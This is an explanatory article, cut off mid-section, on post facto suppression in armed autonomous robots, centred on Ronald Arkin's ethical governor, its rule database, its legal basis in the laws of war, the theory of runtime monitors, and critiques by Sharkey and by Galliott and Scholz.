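# Post facto suppression: vetoing, aborting and correcting a robot's lethal action after it has decided

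## What it means to stop a robot after it has decided

Post facto suppression restrains an armed robot after it has chosen an action, such as releasing a missile. A separate part of the robot checks the chosen action against a set of rules and blocks it if it breaks any of them. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, recommended the method in 2007 for robots that might use lethal force without a human pulling the trigger. His laboratory then built the best-known example, the ethical governor, with money from the US Army Research Office.

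Arkin's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009) describes the laboratory's test of the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers inside a zone where its orders allow attacks, and identifies them with confidence. The control software issues the command to fire. But the soldiers are at a funeral in a cemetery, and one of the governor's rules forbids attacks close to cultural property, which in this simulation includes cemeteries. The governor blocks the command before it reaches the weapons and passes the reason to the planning software, and the aircraft continues its mission.

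The *controller* is the part of the robot that chooses actions. Programmers may write its behaviour by hand, as Arkin's team did, or a learning algorithm may produce it from data. The *supervisory layer* is a separate component that checks the controller's chosen actions and can block, change or stop them. The ethical governor is one such layer. A *veto* is when the layer blocks an action before it starts.

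A controller has "decided", in the roboticists' sense, once it has issued a command. This doesn't imply that it has a mind. In a chapter for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), Arkin points out that philosophers tie autonomy to free will and moral agency, while roboticists mean only that people have delegated a decision to a machine they programmed.

The "fact" in "post facto" is the robot's decision to attack, though the phrase can suggest that somebody is already dead. In the cemetery case, nobody has fired yet. A different approach is to design the controller so that it never proposes a forbidden attack. Arkin's team deliberately left such constraints out of the simulation. Their controller proposed an attack on every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have something to block, but they expected a robot meant for real use to have constraints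 in its controller as well. The cemetery scenario therefore shows that the governor can block a bad command, but not how often a well-designed controller would issue one.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, state the requirement in set notation. Let P be the set of all responses the robot can make, P<sub>l-unethical</sub> the set of all unethical lethal responses, and ρ the response the controller produces in a given situation. The governor has to guarantee that no ρ in P<sub>l-unethical</sub> reaches the actuators, the hardware that carries out commands. It passes on any acceptable ρ, and replaces any ρ in P<sub>l-unethical</sub> with an acceptable alternative or with the null response ø, which means doing nothing. Most of the difficulty is in how software could tell which responses belong to the forbidden set, and the definition leaves that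 open.

The word "governor" comes from the steam engine. In James Watt's device, two weighted balls spin with the engine and swing outward as it speeds up, pulling a linkage that narrows the steam valve and slows the engine. The device works without any redesign of the engine itself. Arkin and colleagues similarly describe their governor as largely "a bolt-on component" between the robot's control architecture and its actuators, though it enforces ethical limits instead of speed limits. The comparison fits the governor's position better than its function. Engine speed moves the balls directly, but a sensor can't directly register whether a man with a shovel is a civilian, so software has to infer it from other evidence. Watt's governor also slows the engine gradually, while releasing a bomb can't be done by degrees.

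### Three moments for stepping in

A supervisory layer can act before the robot releases a weapon, while the weapon is on its way, or after it has taken effect.

A veto before the weapon is released can prevent the harm completely. The ethical governor works at this stage, evaluating a lethal response after the controller has generated it and before the robot carries it out.

After a weapon has been fired or released, whether it can still be stopped depends on its type. A bullet can't be recalled. A guided missile with a working data link may still accept a command to turn away or disarm itself, up to a *point of no return*, the last moment at which it can be stopped or diverted. In an invented example, a guided bomb takes 30 seconds to fall and can still steer into an empty field until 8 seconds before impact. If a bus turns into the target area 15 seconds before impact, the layer has 7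 seconds to detect the bus, conclude that the attack has become impermissible and send the new command. If the bus appears 5 seconds before impact, even a perfect check comes too late to divert the bomb.

Once a lethal action has taken effect, the layer can no longer suppress it and can only limit what the robot does next. That matters if the robot still has three missiles and the same faulty information about the battlefield. Arkin's ethical adaptor limits the robot by withdrawing its weapons after unexpected harm.

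As a strike proceeds, the suppression layer gets better evidence but has fewer ways to prevent harm. Before release, it relies on a forecast of what the weapon will do. During flight, it may have a more recent view of the target. After impact, it can compare the damage with the forecast, but the people it might have protected have already been hurt.

### Four outcomes

If we ignore for now the layer's power to alter an action, each check ends in a pass or a veto. The action is in fact either permissible or impermissible, so there are four possible outcomes.

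| | The layer lets the action through | The layer blocks the action |
|---|---|---|
| **The action is permissible** | Correct pass | False veto |
| **The action is impermissible** | Missed violation | Correct veto |

An action is "permissible" here if the law and the robot's orders allow it given the real situation on the ground, even if the layer's own rules give a different result. A layer can therefore apply every rule correctly and still err in either direction. It may veto a lawful attack because its map shows a hospital that closed years ago, or pass an unlawful one because a field hospital opened yesterday and is not yet on any map.

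A lawyer could dispute even the cemetery case. Enemy soldiers generally remain lawful targets at a funeral unless they have surrendered or been put out of action by wounds or sickness. The rule in Arkin's prototype is also broader than the legal text attached to it. The text prohibits attacks on cultural property, while the machine-readable version forbids engaging any identified target near a cultural landmark. The veto is therefore correct under the prototype's rules but might be a false veto under the law alone, depending on the mourners, the graves and the weapon. Anyone who reports an error rate for a supervisory layer has to say which standard they used.

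The two errors also harm different people. A missed violation can kill civilians or soldiers who have surrendered. A false veto spares a target that may go on to attack friendly troops. False vetoes are also harder to notice, because nobody sees what the blocked attack would have done.

### The law behind the rules

The standards come mostly from the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, and from the orders for the particular mission.

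*Distinction*, which Arkin's papers call discrimination, requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. For a robot this is first a hard problem of perception, since a lawful target can become a protected prisoner within a minute.

*Proportionality* applies even when the target is lawful. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and the treaty doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. If software makes the comparison, somebody has to specify how it weighs them.

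*Military necessity* permits only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, and it does not justify breaking the other rules. Arkin's prototype reduces it to a grade from one to five for each target, with higher grades allowing more collateral damage. The grade is convenient for a program but much narrower than the legal idea.

*Rules of engagement* are directives from a military command on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law but cannot authorise what the law forbids. One rule in the simulation barred attacks outside the mission boundaries. Rules can also require an attack, and Arkin's governor lets the robot fire only if an active rule does so. The governor therefore also vetoes a lawful attack that no active rule requires.

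Arkin and colleagues add the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The older doctrine of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, so long as they are proportionate. Under Walzer's principle, the attacker must also try to keep those deaths as low as possible. A supervisory layer that applies it must therefore check whether the proposed attack is tolerable and also search for another weapon or aiming point that would kill fewer bystanders.

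### From the 2007 report to the present

Arkin's project began in 2006 with a three-year, $300,000 grant from the Army Research Office, according to Communications of the ACM. The first year went to a survey of opinion, the second to design and the third to a working prototype. Arkin told the magazine that the idea was "a hard sell" and that the sum was far smaller than his earlier defence grants.

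The design appeared in a 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*. Its abstract, reproduced in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007), lists post facto suppression first among four recommendations. Another is to build ethical constraints into the robot's behaviour from the start, so that the controller proposes fewer bad actions. Arkin also recommends an "affective" function, in practice a variable modelled on guilt, which changes the robot's behaviour after it has done something unethical. The other recommendation is a component that advises human operators of their responsibility for deploying the robot.

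Arkin meant the four components to work together. Constraints in the controller reduce the number of impermissible commands, and the supervisory layer is meant to veto those that still get through. If it misses one, the guilt variable limits repeats of the error. The advisory component advises the people who send the robot out. The veto is the only one of the four that can halt an impermissible command once the controller has issued it, but it would be unfair to the design to judge the veto as if it had to prevent every impermissible action alone.

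Arkin's motive, set out in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, was his conviction that robots can behave more ethically in battle than people, though he does not expect them to be perfect. A robot need not shoot first to save itself, and it can do without anger and fear. He cites a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office on troops in Iraq, in which roughly 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, a category that included needless damage to property. Just under 10% said that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. These figures are decent evidence that human restraint fails under stress, but they don't show that software can recognise a noncombatant, and a supervisory layer depends on that ability.

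The opinion survey from the project's first year gave some support to the idea of a veto. Arkin reports that 59% of participants thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, and 66% wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. But 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life at all, in open warfare or in covert operations. The survey is a poor guide to public opinion, because it was conducted online, the typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, and only 11% of respondents were women. Refusing a human order also differs from blocking a command that the robot's own controller produced, which is what the cemetery veto did.

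By September 2009 the laboratory had prototypes of the governor, the guilt mechanism and the responsibility advisor, all running in MissionLab, its software for specifying and simulating robot missions. The conclusion of the 2007 report, quoted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008), had described the work as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". When asked whether the Pentagon intended to use the system, Arkin told Communications of the ACM, "You have to ask them." He explained that researchers hand in a project and get little or no feedback.

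Other researchers took up the idea, mostly for purposes other than weapons. Arkin's UNODA chapter describes a governor for a small humanoid robot that intervenes when the relationship between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver starts to go wrong, using rules from occupational therapy manuals. It keeps the name and the rule-checking, but supervises the behaviour of two people instead of the robot's. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School tested constraints that keep an undersea vehicle out of forbidden areas during a search. A team in Bristol came closer to the original arrangement by putting a separate ethical layer on top of an ordinary robot controller. The layer predicted the consequences of proposed actions, and the team tested it on two small humanoids.

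Weapons with some autonomy were already in service by then. According to the same chapter, at least 30 countries had, or were developing, systems in which a human remains in charge without directly supervising each use of force, including close-in guns that defend ships. Software that checks the ethics of an attack was much less developed. In November 2017 Arkin placed the whole field in the "very early stages of basic research" and thought that battlefield use was probably a decade or two away. His forecast depends on robots learning to identify targets accurately and to measure their own uncertainty. Arkin and colleagues state this assumption and concede that robots could not yet do this in most situations when they wrote.

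## Writing the rules that the layer enforces

A supervisory layer needs rules that a program can evaluate as true or false, so somebody has to translate treaties and military orders into that form. In Arkin's ethical governor, each translated rule is a *constraint* that either forbids a lethal action (a prohibition) or requires one (an obligation). The cemetery veto came from a single constraint with a short record.

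| Field | What it holds | Entry in the cultural-property rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Whether the rule forbids or requires lethal force | Prohibition |
| Origin | The source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Brief description | A label for human readers | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | The legal text behind the rule | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
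| Active | Whether the rule is in force on this mission | Active |
| Classification | The principle it belongs to, such as discrimination or proportionality | Not shown in the published example |
| Logical form | The condition under which the rule applies | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The verdict depends on the type, the active flag and the logical form. The classification only sets the order in which the software works through the rules. The origin and the descriptions explain a veto to the operator and supply text for the responsibility advisor. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) sets out the advisor's design. The governor doesn't compare the legal text with the logical form, so if a programmer mistranslates the law, the governor applies the mistranslation and shows the operator the correct legal text as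 its reason.

The prototype's logical forms use propositional logic, which joins whole statements with words like AND and NOT. "TargetDiscriminated" is one such statement, true when the software has identified the target with enough confidence. These rules can't represent a distance or a degree of doubt, so other software has to evaluate those first. Arkin's team expected that others could replace the logic with a more sophisticated reasoning engine.

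### Lasting rules and mission rules

The governor keeps its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds prohibitions that apply on every mission, mainly from the laws of war, such as a ban on bombing hospitals. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, such as the boundary of the mission area. These rules can be prohibitions or obligations. Changing the long-term rules requires "two-key permission", so one person can't do it alone.

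Mission rules can't loosen the lasting ones either. The governor checks the active prohibitions from both databases and blocks an attack if any one of them applies. A planner can't authorise an attack on a convoy parked against a cathedral by adding the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged".

The two keys protect the records but not the information used to apply them. If somebody deletes a monastery from the robot's map, the prohibition won't apply to it, even though every constraint is intact. An operator can also bypass a rule through its active flag, which Arkin's team meant to mark operator overrides as well.

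### Why the governor asks for an obligation

The governor blocks any attack that no active obligation requires, even if no prohibition applies. A gap in the list of obligations therefore keeps the robot from shooting. If the rules require attacks on tanks and convoys but don't mention fishing boats, the robot may not attack armed men it finds in fishing boats. With no rules loaded, it could fire at nobody. Arkin could instead have let the robot fire at any enemy target that no rule protects, but then any gap in the list of prohibitions would have allowed an attack. Such a robot could attack the men in the boats, and with no rules loaded it could fire at any identified enemy.

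This default protects people only if the obligations are narrow, because the robot may fire when every prohibition is false and just one obligation is true. The prototype's obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" covers every convoy that the software classifies as enemy, correctly or not. For convoys, protection therefore depends almost entirely on the prohibitions and the later limits on collateral damage.

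The term "obligation" also overstates what the mechanism does. The governor evaluates only the lethal actions that the controller proposes, so an obligation cannot make the controller propose an attack. In practice, the obligation is a second condition for releasing a weapon.

The scheme has no category for shots the robot may take but need not. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues write that the laws of war contain prohibitions, permissions and obligations. In their example of a permission, it may be lawful to shoot at child soldiers who are openly hostile, but a soldier might still look for another course. In the prototype, the governor approves the attack if an obligation covers the children's unit and the other checks pass. Adding a category of permitted attacks would help only if somebody also programmed the robot to use that discretion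 well.

### One rule up close

The cultural-property rule applies to a tank beside a museum as well as to the soldiers at the funeral, regardless of what the soldiers are doing or which weapon the robot would use.

The requirement that the robot has identified the target seems backwards, because on its own the rule doesn't protect a cathedral when an unidentified vehicle is outside it. The governor avoids this problem by checking identification separately, before the prohibitions, and holding fire if the identification isn't good enough. A programmer who copied the rule into a system without that check would leave the cathedral unprotected.

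The rule also doesn't specify what distance counts as "proximity", or whether to measure it from a building's walls or from the edge of its grounds. The right distance depends on the weapon. In the hypothetical weapon data that Arkin's team used, the radius of structural damage is half a foot for a chain gun, 10 feet for a Hellfire missile and 500 feet for a GBU-12 bomb. If a programmer set proximity at 200 feet, for example, the rule would block gunfire at a target 150 feet from a chapel, even though the gunfire couldn't damage the chapel, but it would not block a bomb aimed 400 feet away that could.

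The prototype treated a hospital more sensibly. In another of its scenarios, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital, but the governor's initial check finds that no prohibition is violated. The hospital becomes an obstacle only when the governor tests a bomb-release position whose predicted damage area would cover the building. Testing for harm to the building is closer to the purpose of the law than testing where the target is.

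The logical form also omits two legal exceptions. The rule's full description resembles Article 27 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, which requires attackers to spare such buildings "as far as possible", provided that nobody is using them for military purposes at the time. The 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property also allows a waiver where military necessity imperatively requires it. The prototype's text on civilian hospitals has a similar gap. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a hospital can lose its protection if people use it to commit acts harmful to the enemy, though normally only after a warning.

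A programmer could add "AND NOT LandmarkInMilitaryUse" to the cultural rule, but a sensor or a person would then have to determine whether the landmark is in military use. If software mistook a camera tripod for a machine gun, the exception could let the robot destroy a bell tower. Without the exception, the rule would wrongly block an attack on a sniper in the tower. That is probably the better mistake for an automatic veto, although it could leave troops exposed to the sniper's fire.

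### What blocking can enforce in principle

A layer that can only block actions may be unable to enforce even a perfectly worded rule. Fred Schneider worked out this limit for computer security in *Enforceable Security Policies*, which considers monitors that check a program one step at a time and stop it when its next step would break a policy. Such a monitor's decisions can depend on what the program has done so far but not on what it will do later.

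Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only *safety properties*. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens. Any sequence of actions that breaks it must do so at a definite point, after which nothing can repair the breach. Let P(σ) mean that a sequence of actions σ obeys the rule. Then P is a safety property if, for every σ that breaks it,

there is a finite opening part σ′ of σ such that P(τ) is false for every sequence τ that begins with σ′.

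"Never bomb a hospital" fits the definition, because nothing done later can undo the bombing. Rules that depend on earlier events can fit too. In one of Schneider's examples, a rule forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and moves from the first to the second when the program reads a file. The "file read" state has no permitted transition for sending a message, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send one. In the same way, a weapon's monitor could forbid firing at a person after that person has surrendered.

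Safety properties are convenient for people who write rules. Monitors running together enforce all of their policies, so one team can write the hospital rule and another the mission boundary. Enforcing a stricter rule also enforces a looser one. But a robot that never fires satisfies every prohibition, so Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, require a monitor to be both *sound* and *transparent*. A sound monitor lets through only behaviour that obeys the policy, and a transparent one preserves the meaning of behaviour that was already acceptable. On a weapon, a monitor that isn't sound misses violations, and one that isn't transparent issues false vetoes. Both errors are measured against the written rule, not the actual situation.

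The definitions of the actions matter as much as the rules. Schneider warns that a ban on sending messages fails unless "Send" covers every way the program can send one, including routes deep in its code. The ethical governor checks only lethal actions, so its designers have to decide what counts as one. If "lethal action" means only releasing the drone's own weapons, the governor won't check a drone that points a laser at a house so that another aircraft can bomb it.

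#### The duty to rescue

A pure veto can't enforce the duties in war that require people to act. After a battle at sea, for instance, the Second Geneva Convention requires the parties to take all possible measures to search for and collect the shipwrecked.

Schneider's closest example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but the seller can then do nothing at all. The monitor can't guarantee delivery, because the seller might always deliver later, so there is no definite point at which the rule is broken. Likewise, once a robot boat has seen a sailor in the water, a layer could block every action except rescue, but the boat could still drift while the sailor drowns.

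A deadline doesn't solve the problem. "Rescue the sailor within ten minutes" is a safety property, since the breach happens at the end of the tenth minute. But a monitor enforces a rule by stopping the event that would break it, and here that event is the passage of time, which the monitor can't stop. Schneider concludes that no monitor of this type can enforce a real-time deadline. The layer has the same difficulty with other events it can't control. It can block a bomb release, but once a bomb has been released, nothing in the layer can stop a civilian from walking into the target area.

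Ligatti and colleagues analyse a more powerful monitor, the *edit automaton*, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They prove that it can enforce every reasonable safety property and some other rules, including a rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. The automaton can hold back the program's actions, while the program continues as if they had taken effect, and release them once the audit occurs. If the program never performs the audit, none of its actions take effect.

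The layer might save the sailor by inserting an action, though not by holding actions back. It could radio the sailor's position to a rescue service without waiting for the controller to propose it. Whether it could insert the rescue itself depends on the equipment and on whether the boat can reach the sailor. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor in a real system can't insert some actions, and can't safely postpone others because their effects depend on timing. For example, a monitor can't postpone a shot at a moving vehicle.

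Some laboratory robots, including the Bristol team's humanoids, have layers that can add actions. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, reports that Vanderelst and Winfield based their layer on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. If the layer predicts a violation, it interrupts the robot's plan and sets new goals. Nallur considers the arrangement fragile because even a typing error in the code could reverse the robot's priorities. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, found that most of the ethical layers they surveyed could only veto or rank actions that the underlying system suggested.

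### When rules conflict

When an obligation conflicts with a prohibition, the governor gives priority to the prohibition and the robot holds its fire. This works because the robot can always do nothing, and the prototype treats doing nothing as acceptable.

Doing nothing isn't always acceptable. An unmanned aircraft with a failing engine, for example, may have to choose between a field with people in it and a route that breaks the rules of the air. Dennis and Fisher describe a system called ETHAN that labels each plan with the principles it would violate and ranks the plans by a policy written for the context. Its developers verified that it chose a plan that violated a principle only when every other option was worse. They did this with model checking, an exhaustive search of a program's possible behaviour. People still had to write the policy that determined which options were worse.

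Conflicts also cause a logical problem, because in standard logic a contradiction allows a program to derive any conclusion, including both "fire" and "don't fire". Nallur reports that the developers of an early rule-based governor found its guarantees hard to maintain once the rules or the situation contained even simple contradictions.

Normative supervisors, which Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2021 for agents that learn by trial and error, use *defeasible deontic logic* instead. Deontic logic represents what an agent must, may and must not do. "Defeasible" means that a rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger rule overrides it. A programmer could write the cultural-property rule as a general ban and add a rule that permits an attack when the enemy is using the building and there is no alternative. Ranking the exception above the ban removes the contradiction, and both rules stay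 readable.

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022), the supervisor translates the agent's current state and the applicable norms into this logic and passes them to a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from them. This suits a learned controller, which may contain no readable rules. Neufeld used the prover's conclusions during training to decide when to punish the agent, so that it would learn to avoid violations. This is prevention inside the controller rather than post facto suppression, but it shows that the same rules can be used for both. In either case, a person has to rank the rules beforehand, which for a weapon includes deciding when a military need outranks protecting a church.

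### A much shorter rulebook

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, would leave out most of this reasoning. They propose a "minimally-just" weapon that refuses to attack a short list of protected things but does not try to judge whether an attack is justified overall. The list includes protective symbols such as the red cross, protected sites, and people who are surrendering or already out of the fight. A human chooses the target. If the weapon then detects something unexpected and protected in the target area, it abandons the order and follows a failsafe instruction.

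Galliott and Scholz contrast this with Arkin's governor, which they call the most advanced attempt at a "maximally-just" system. They argue that complex rules about proportionality and engagement create more chances for fatal errors, particularly where interests conflict. They somewhat overstate how complex the governor was, since the prototype's rules were simple propositional statements. But the criticism applies to Arkin's wider ambition.

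The short list suits a veto well. "Don't strike when a red cross is in the target area" is a safety property, and it needs no estimate of military advantage. But the default is more permissive than that of Arkin's governor, which blocks every attack that no obligation covers. The minimally-just weapon carries out the human's order unless it recognises something on its list, so it won't block an attack on a refugee camp if the list omits refugee camps.

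Galliott and Scholz restrict the refusal to unexpected protected objects, partly so that enemies can't shield themselves by painting red crosses on their buildings. If the people choosing targets already know about a symbol, they decide what to do about it, and the weapon doesn't interfere. This means the weapon also wouldn't stop a commander who knowingly orders an attack on a real hospital, so the rule is much better at preventing mistakes than deliberate crimes.

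Even a short list works only if the system can recognize the things it covers. A red cross painted on a roof may be visible to a camera but not to a radar. Researchers have fooled image classifiers with altered stop signs, and somebody might disguise a protective symbol in the same way. Galliott and Scholz cite later trials in which a different type of recognition system read the altered signs correctly, but they accept that the question needs more research.

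### Can any list replace judgement?

Nallur's more basic objection to rulebooks is that designers have to choose the rules in advance, and war produces situations they didn't foresee. He also argues that discrimination and proportionality are fundamentally difficult to assess, which makes it hard to derive constraints from them, and that no known ethical governor could determine whether a response is proportionate. Some writers think critics ask too much of the machines. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), for example, argues that critics misunderstand what the law of distinction requires, but it doesn't supply a formula for proportionality.

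Arkin and colleagues treat legal compliance as only part of ethics. Their later paper also considers factors such as honour and the long-term effect of an attack on the local population. They rely on a military lawyer to set the minimum legal standard they score a weapon against. So people still exercise judgement, though they now do much of it before the mission.

A partial list of rules can be useful without capturing all of the law. A weapon that recognises an unexpected red cross and turns away has prevented a violation, even if it can't assess proportionality. The objection that rules can't capture the law is weak against a rule about a hospital at known coordinates, stronger against a rule about recognising surrender, and strongest against any formula for excessive civilian harm.

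The partial list's effect on safety depends on whether a human still selects the targets. Galliott and Scholz would add it to weapons that humans already aim, so each correct refusal is a gain and the main drawback is false vetoes. If an armed force used the same list to justify taking the human out of target selection, no person would judge the cases the list leaves out. The robot could then commit more violations than the weapon it replaced, even if every rule on the list worked perfectly.

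## Checking a proposed action step by step

The ethical governor's rules work on statements that are true or false, but a robot's sensors produce images and measurements. So when the controller proposes a shot, the governor must first turn the available information into statements about the target.

### The path of one command

Suppose the controller issues a command to fire a missile at a convoy. The command goes to the *evidence generator*, along with sensor data, the boundaries of the mission area and any outside intelligence. The generator turns this information into short logical assertions, such as "Target Within Killzone", and posts them on the *evidence blackboard*, a shared store that the rule-testing software can read.

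The governor then retrieves every active constraint from its two databases. The *constraint interpreter*, a logic program that Arkin's team wrote in Lisp, matches the assertions to the conditions in the constraints and finds which constraints are true. If the attack fails a test, the interpreter sends a suppression message to the *lethality permitter*, the gateway between the controller and the actuators. The permitter changes the command into a non-lethal one. In the prototype, the aircraft resumed its mission. The governor also sends the failed constraints to the planning software so the robot or its human commander can choose another course.

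The governor recomputes the evidence each time the controller proposes an action, so an approval doesn't carry over to the next cycle. If the perception software detects that a soldier has dropped his rifle and raised his hands, the next check uses the new evidence. Recomputing doesn't correct a source that stays wrong, such as an outdated map.

Repeated checks also raise the chance that a random error affects at least one of them. Suppose the perception software mistakes a farmer for a soldier in 1% of cycles, and the controller proposes the attack in 100 cycles. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one check uses the wrong identification is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Errors in consecutive camera frames usually aren't independent, so the real figure would probably be lower. A designer could reduce the risk by requiring the identification to hold for several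 cycles in a row.

### The tests in order

The governor evaluates an attack only while the robot is authorized to use lethal force, military necessity exists and somebody has assumed responsibility. It then runs four tests.

1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty?
2. Are all the active prohibitions false?
3. Is at least one active obligation true?
4. Can the governor find a way to carry out the attack that keeps the expected harm proportionate?

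Let D mean that the identification is good enough, F<sub>1</sub> to F<sub>m</sub> be the prohibitions, O<sub>1</sub> to O<sub>n</sub> the obligations, and P mean that a proportionate attack is available. The robot may fire only if

D ∧ ¬F<sub>1</sub> ∧ … ∧ ¬F<sub>m</sub> ∧ (O<sub>1</sub> ∨ … ∨ O<sub>n</sub>) ∧ P

is true, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Arkin's papers describe the prohibitions as "satisfied" when every one of them is false, which is easy to misread.

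An attack has to pass all four tests, so their order affects only what happens after a refusal. If no obligation applies, the robot holds its fire and continues the mission. If a prohibition applies, the governor checks whether a previously identified target has surrendered or been wounded. If so, it reclassifies the target as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take the person prisoner. Otherwise the robot holds its fire, reports the problem and replans.

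The governor reaches this surrender check only after some prohibition has been evaluated as true, so the check can't protect a surrendering soldier by itself. The database also needs a prohibition on attacking people who have surrendered, and the evidence generator must be able to detect surrender.

The 2012 version of Arkin and colleagues' algorithm holds fire if the governor can't achieve proportionality. An earlier version of the pseudocode went straight from optimising proportionality to engaging the target. The accompanying text did describe blocking attacks that would cause too much harm, but a programmer who copied only the pseudocode could have built a robot that carried out the least harmful attack available even if it would cause too much harm.

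### The cemetery case, line by line

In the cemetery scenario, which Arkin and colleagues modelled loosely on a real event, the evidence generator's assertions included these four:

- Target Within Killzone
- Target Is Discriminated
- Target In Proximity of a Cultural Landmark
- Target Is a Muster (a gathering of soldiers)

The second assertion gets the attack past the identification test. The governor then evaluates the prohibitions, three of which are relevant to the mission.

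| Prohibition | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging enemy units outside the mission boundaries | The soldiers are inside a designated kill zone | False |
| Attacking cultural property | The robot has identified the soldiers, and they are near a cultural landmark | True |
| Attacking civilian hospitals | The hospital is in the mission's other kill zone | False |

The veto comes from the line that requires every prohibition to be false. Both parts of the cultural-property condition are true, so the prohibition is true and the attack fails this check. The soldiers have not surrendered, so the governor blocks the attack and reports which constraint was responsible. The governor never tests the obligations or proportionality, and the scenario doesn't show whether the attack would have passed those tests.

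The test gives no success rate because the controller was designed to attack every identified enemy. Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies assumed targets were identified accurately and supplied that information in advance. The scenario therefore shows that the rule works when "Target Is Discriminated" is on the blackboard, but not that a camera and software could put it there correctly.

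### Can a machine identify the target?

In Arkin's formal design, the perception software describes each possible target with a pair (p, λ), where p is a class, such as "combatant", and λ measures certainty. Before the mission, somebody sets a threshold τ for each class. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack, but it could move to get a better view.

This works only if both the classes and the certainty figures are accurate. Suppose the software labels 100 people as combatants, each with a certainty of 0.95. If that figure is accurate, about 95 of them are combatants. But if only 70 are, a threshold of 0.9 would still let all 100 through the test, including the 30 who are not combatants.

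Arkin and colleagues conceded in 2012 that robots could not yet identify targets this reliably in most situations. The roboticist Noel Sharkey used this gap in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) to argue for a ban on robots that select and attack targets by themselves. Sharkey calls the governor a "back-end system" because it relies entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built.

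Sharkey argues that robots lack three things they would need to tell combatants from civilians. They have no adequate sensors, since cameras and infrared detectors may establish that something is a human but not much more. Programmers also have no definition of a civilian they could turn into code, because Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. And even with good sensors, a robot would lack the common sense and awareness of the battlefield that people use to interpret what they see. Sharkey illustrates these limits with the Israeli Harpy, a weapon that loiters in the air, detects radar signals and checks them against a database. It can tell that a radar isn't friendly, but not whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school.

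The argument from the missing definition is weaker than the other two. A negative definition of civilians works for a robot that holds its fire unless it has positive evidence that someone is a combatant. However, that evidence may be hard to observe. A uniform is visible, but a civilian can also lose protection by taking a direct part in the fighting, and a camera can't easily distinguish a lookout from a man making a phone call. Sharkey also goes too far when he writes that the governor has no inference engine. The prototype had a simple one, though it could only combine statements that other software had supplied.

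Arkin accepts that much of the criticism is true of present technology. He lists distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining", and an IEEE Spectrum article that also argues for such robots describes recognising people who are out of the fight as an unresolved problem. But Arkin expects robots to outperform soldiers eventually. They could use sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls, and combine information from many sources faster than people can. They could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites this as a likely factor in the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure.

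Better sensors would help with physical questions, such as whether a man is carrying a rifle, but much less with whether he is a fighter or a shepherd guarding his flock. Arkin's best argument is that the robot can wait, so it wouldn't have to match a soldier's snap judgement under fire. But waiting helps only if further observation settles the question and the robot's certainty figure correctly reflects its doubt until then.

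Arkin's evidence about soldiers also concerns conduct more than recognition. In the Surgeon General's survey, 17% of soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. A robot without that attitude might avoid some deliberate abuse but still mistake a farmer for a fighter. Sharkey is therefore right that the governor can't supply the ability it depends on. His stronger claim, that human-level discrimination may be impossible to compute, is speculative, and he admits he can't rule out a surprise.

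The governor's identification test depends on a figure for the system's certainty, and getting such figures right was still a problem for newer robots in 2026. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) survey the safety of robots that run on large learned models and perform many kinds of tasks, mostly in civilian settings. They list calibration, the match between a system's stated certainty and its actual accuracy, among the main technical challenges, especially in situations unlike the training data. They consider one older method, comparing the answers of several separately trained models, computationally infeasible for models this large. Developers also rarely have access to all the data behind a model, so it's hard for them to tell when a situation is unfamiliar to it.

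#### Making the problem smaller

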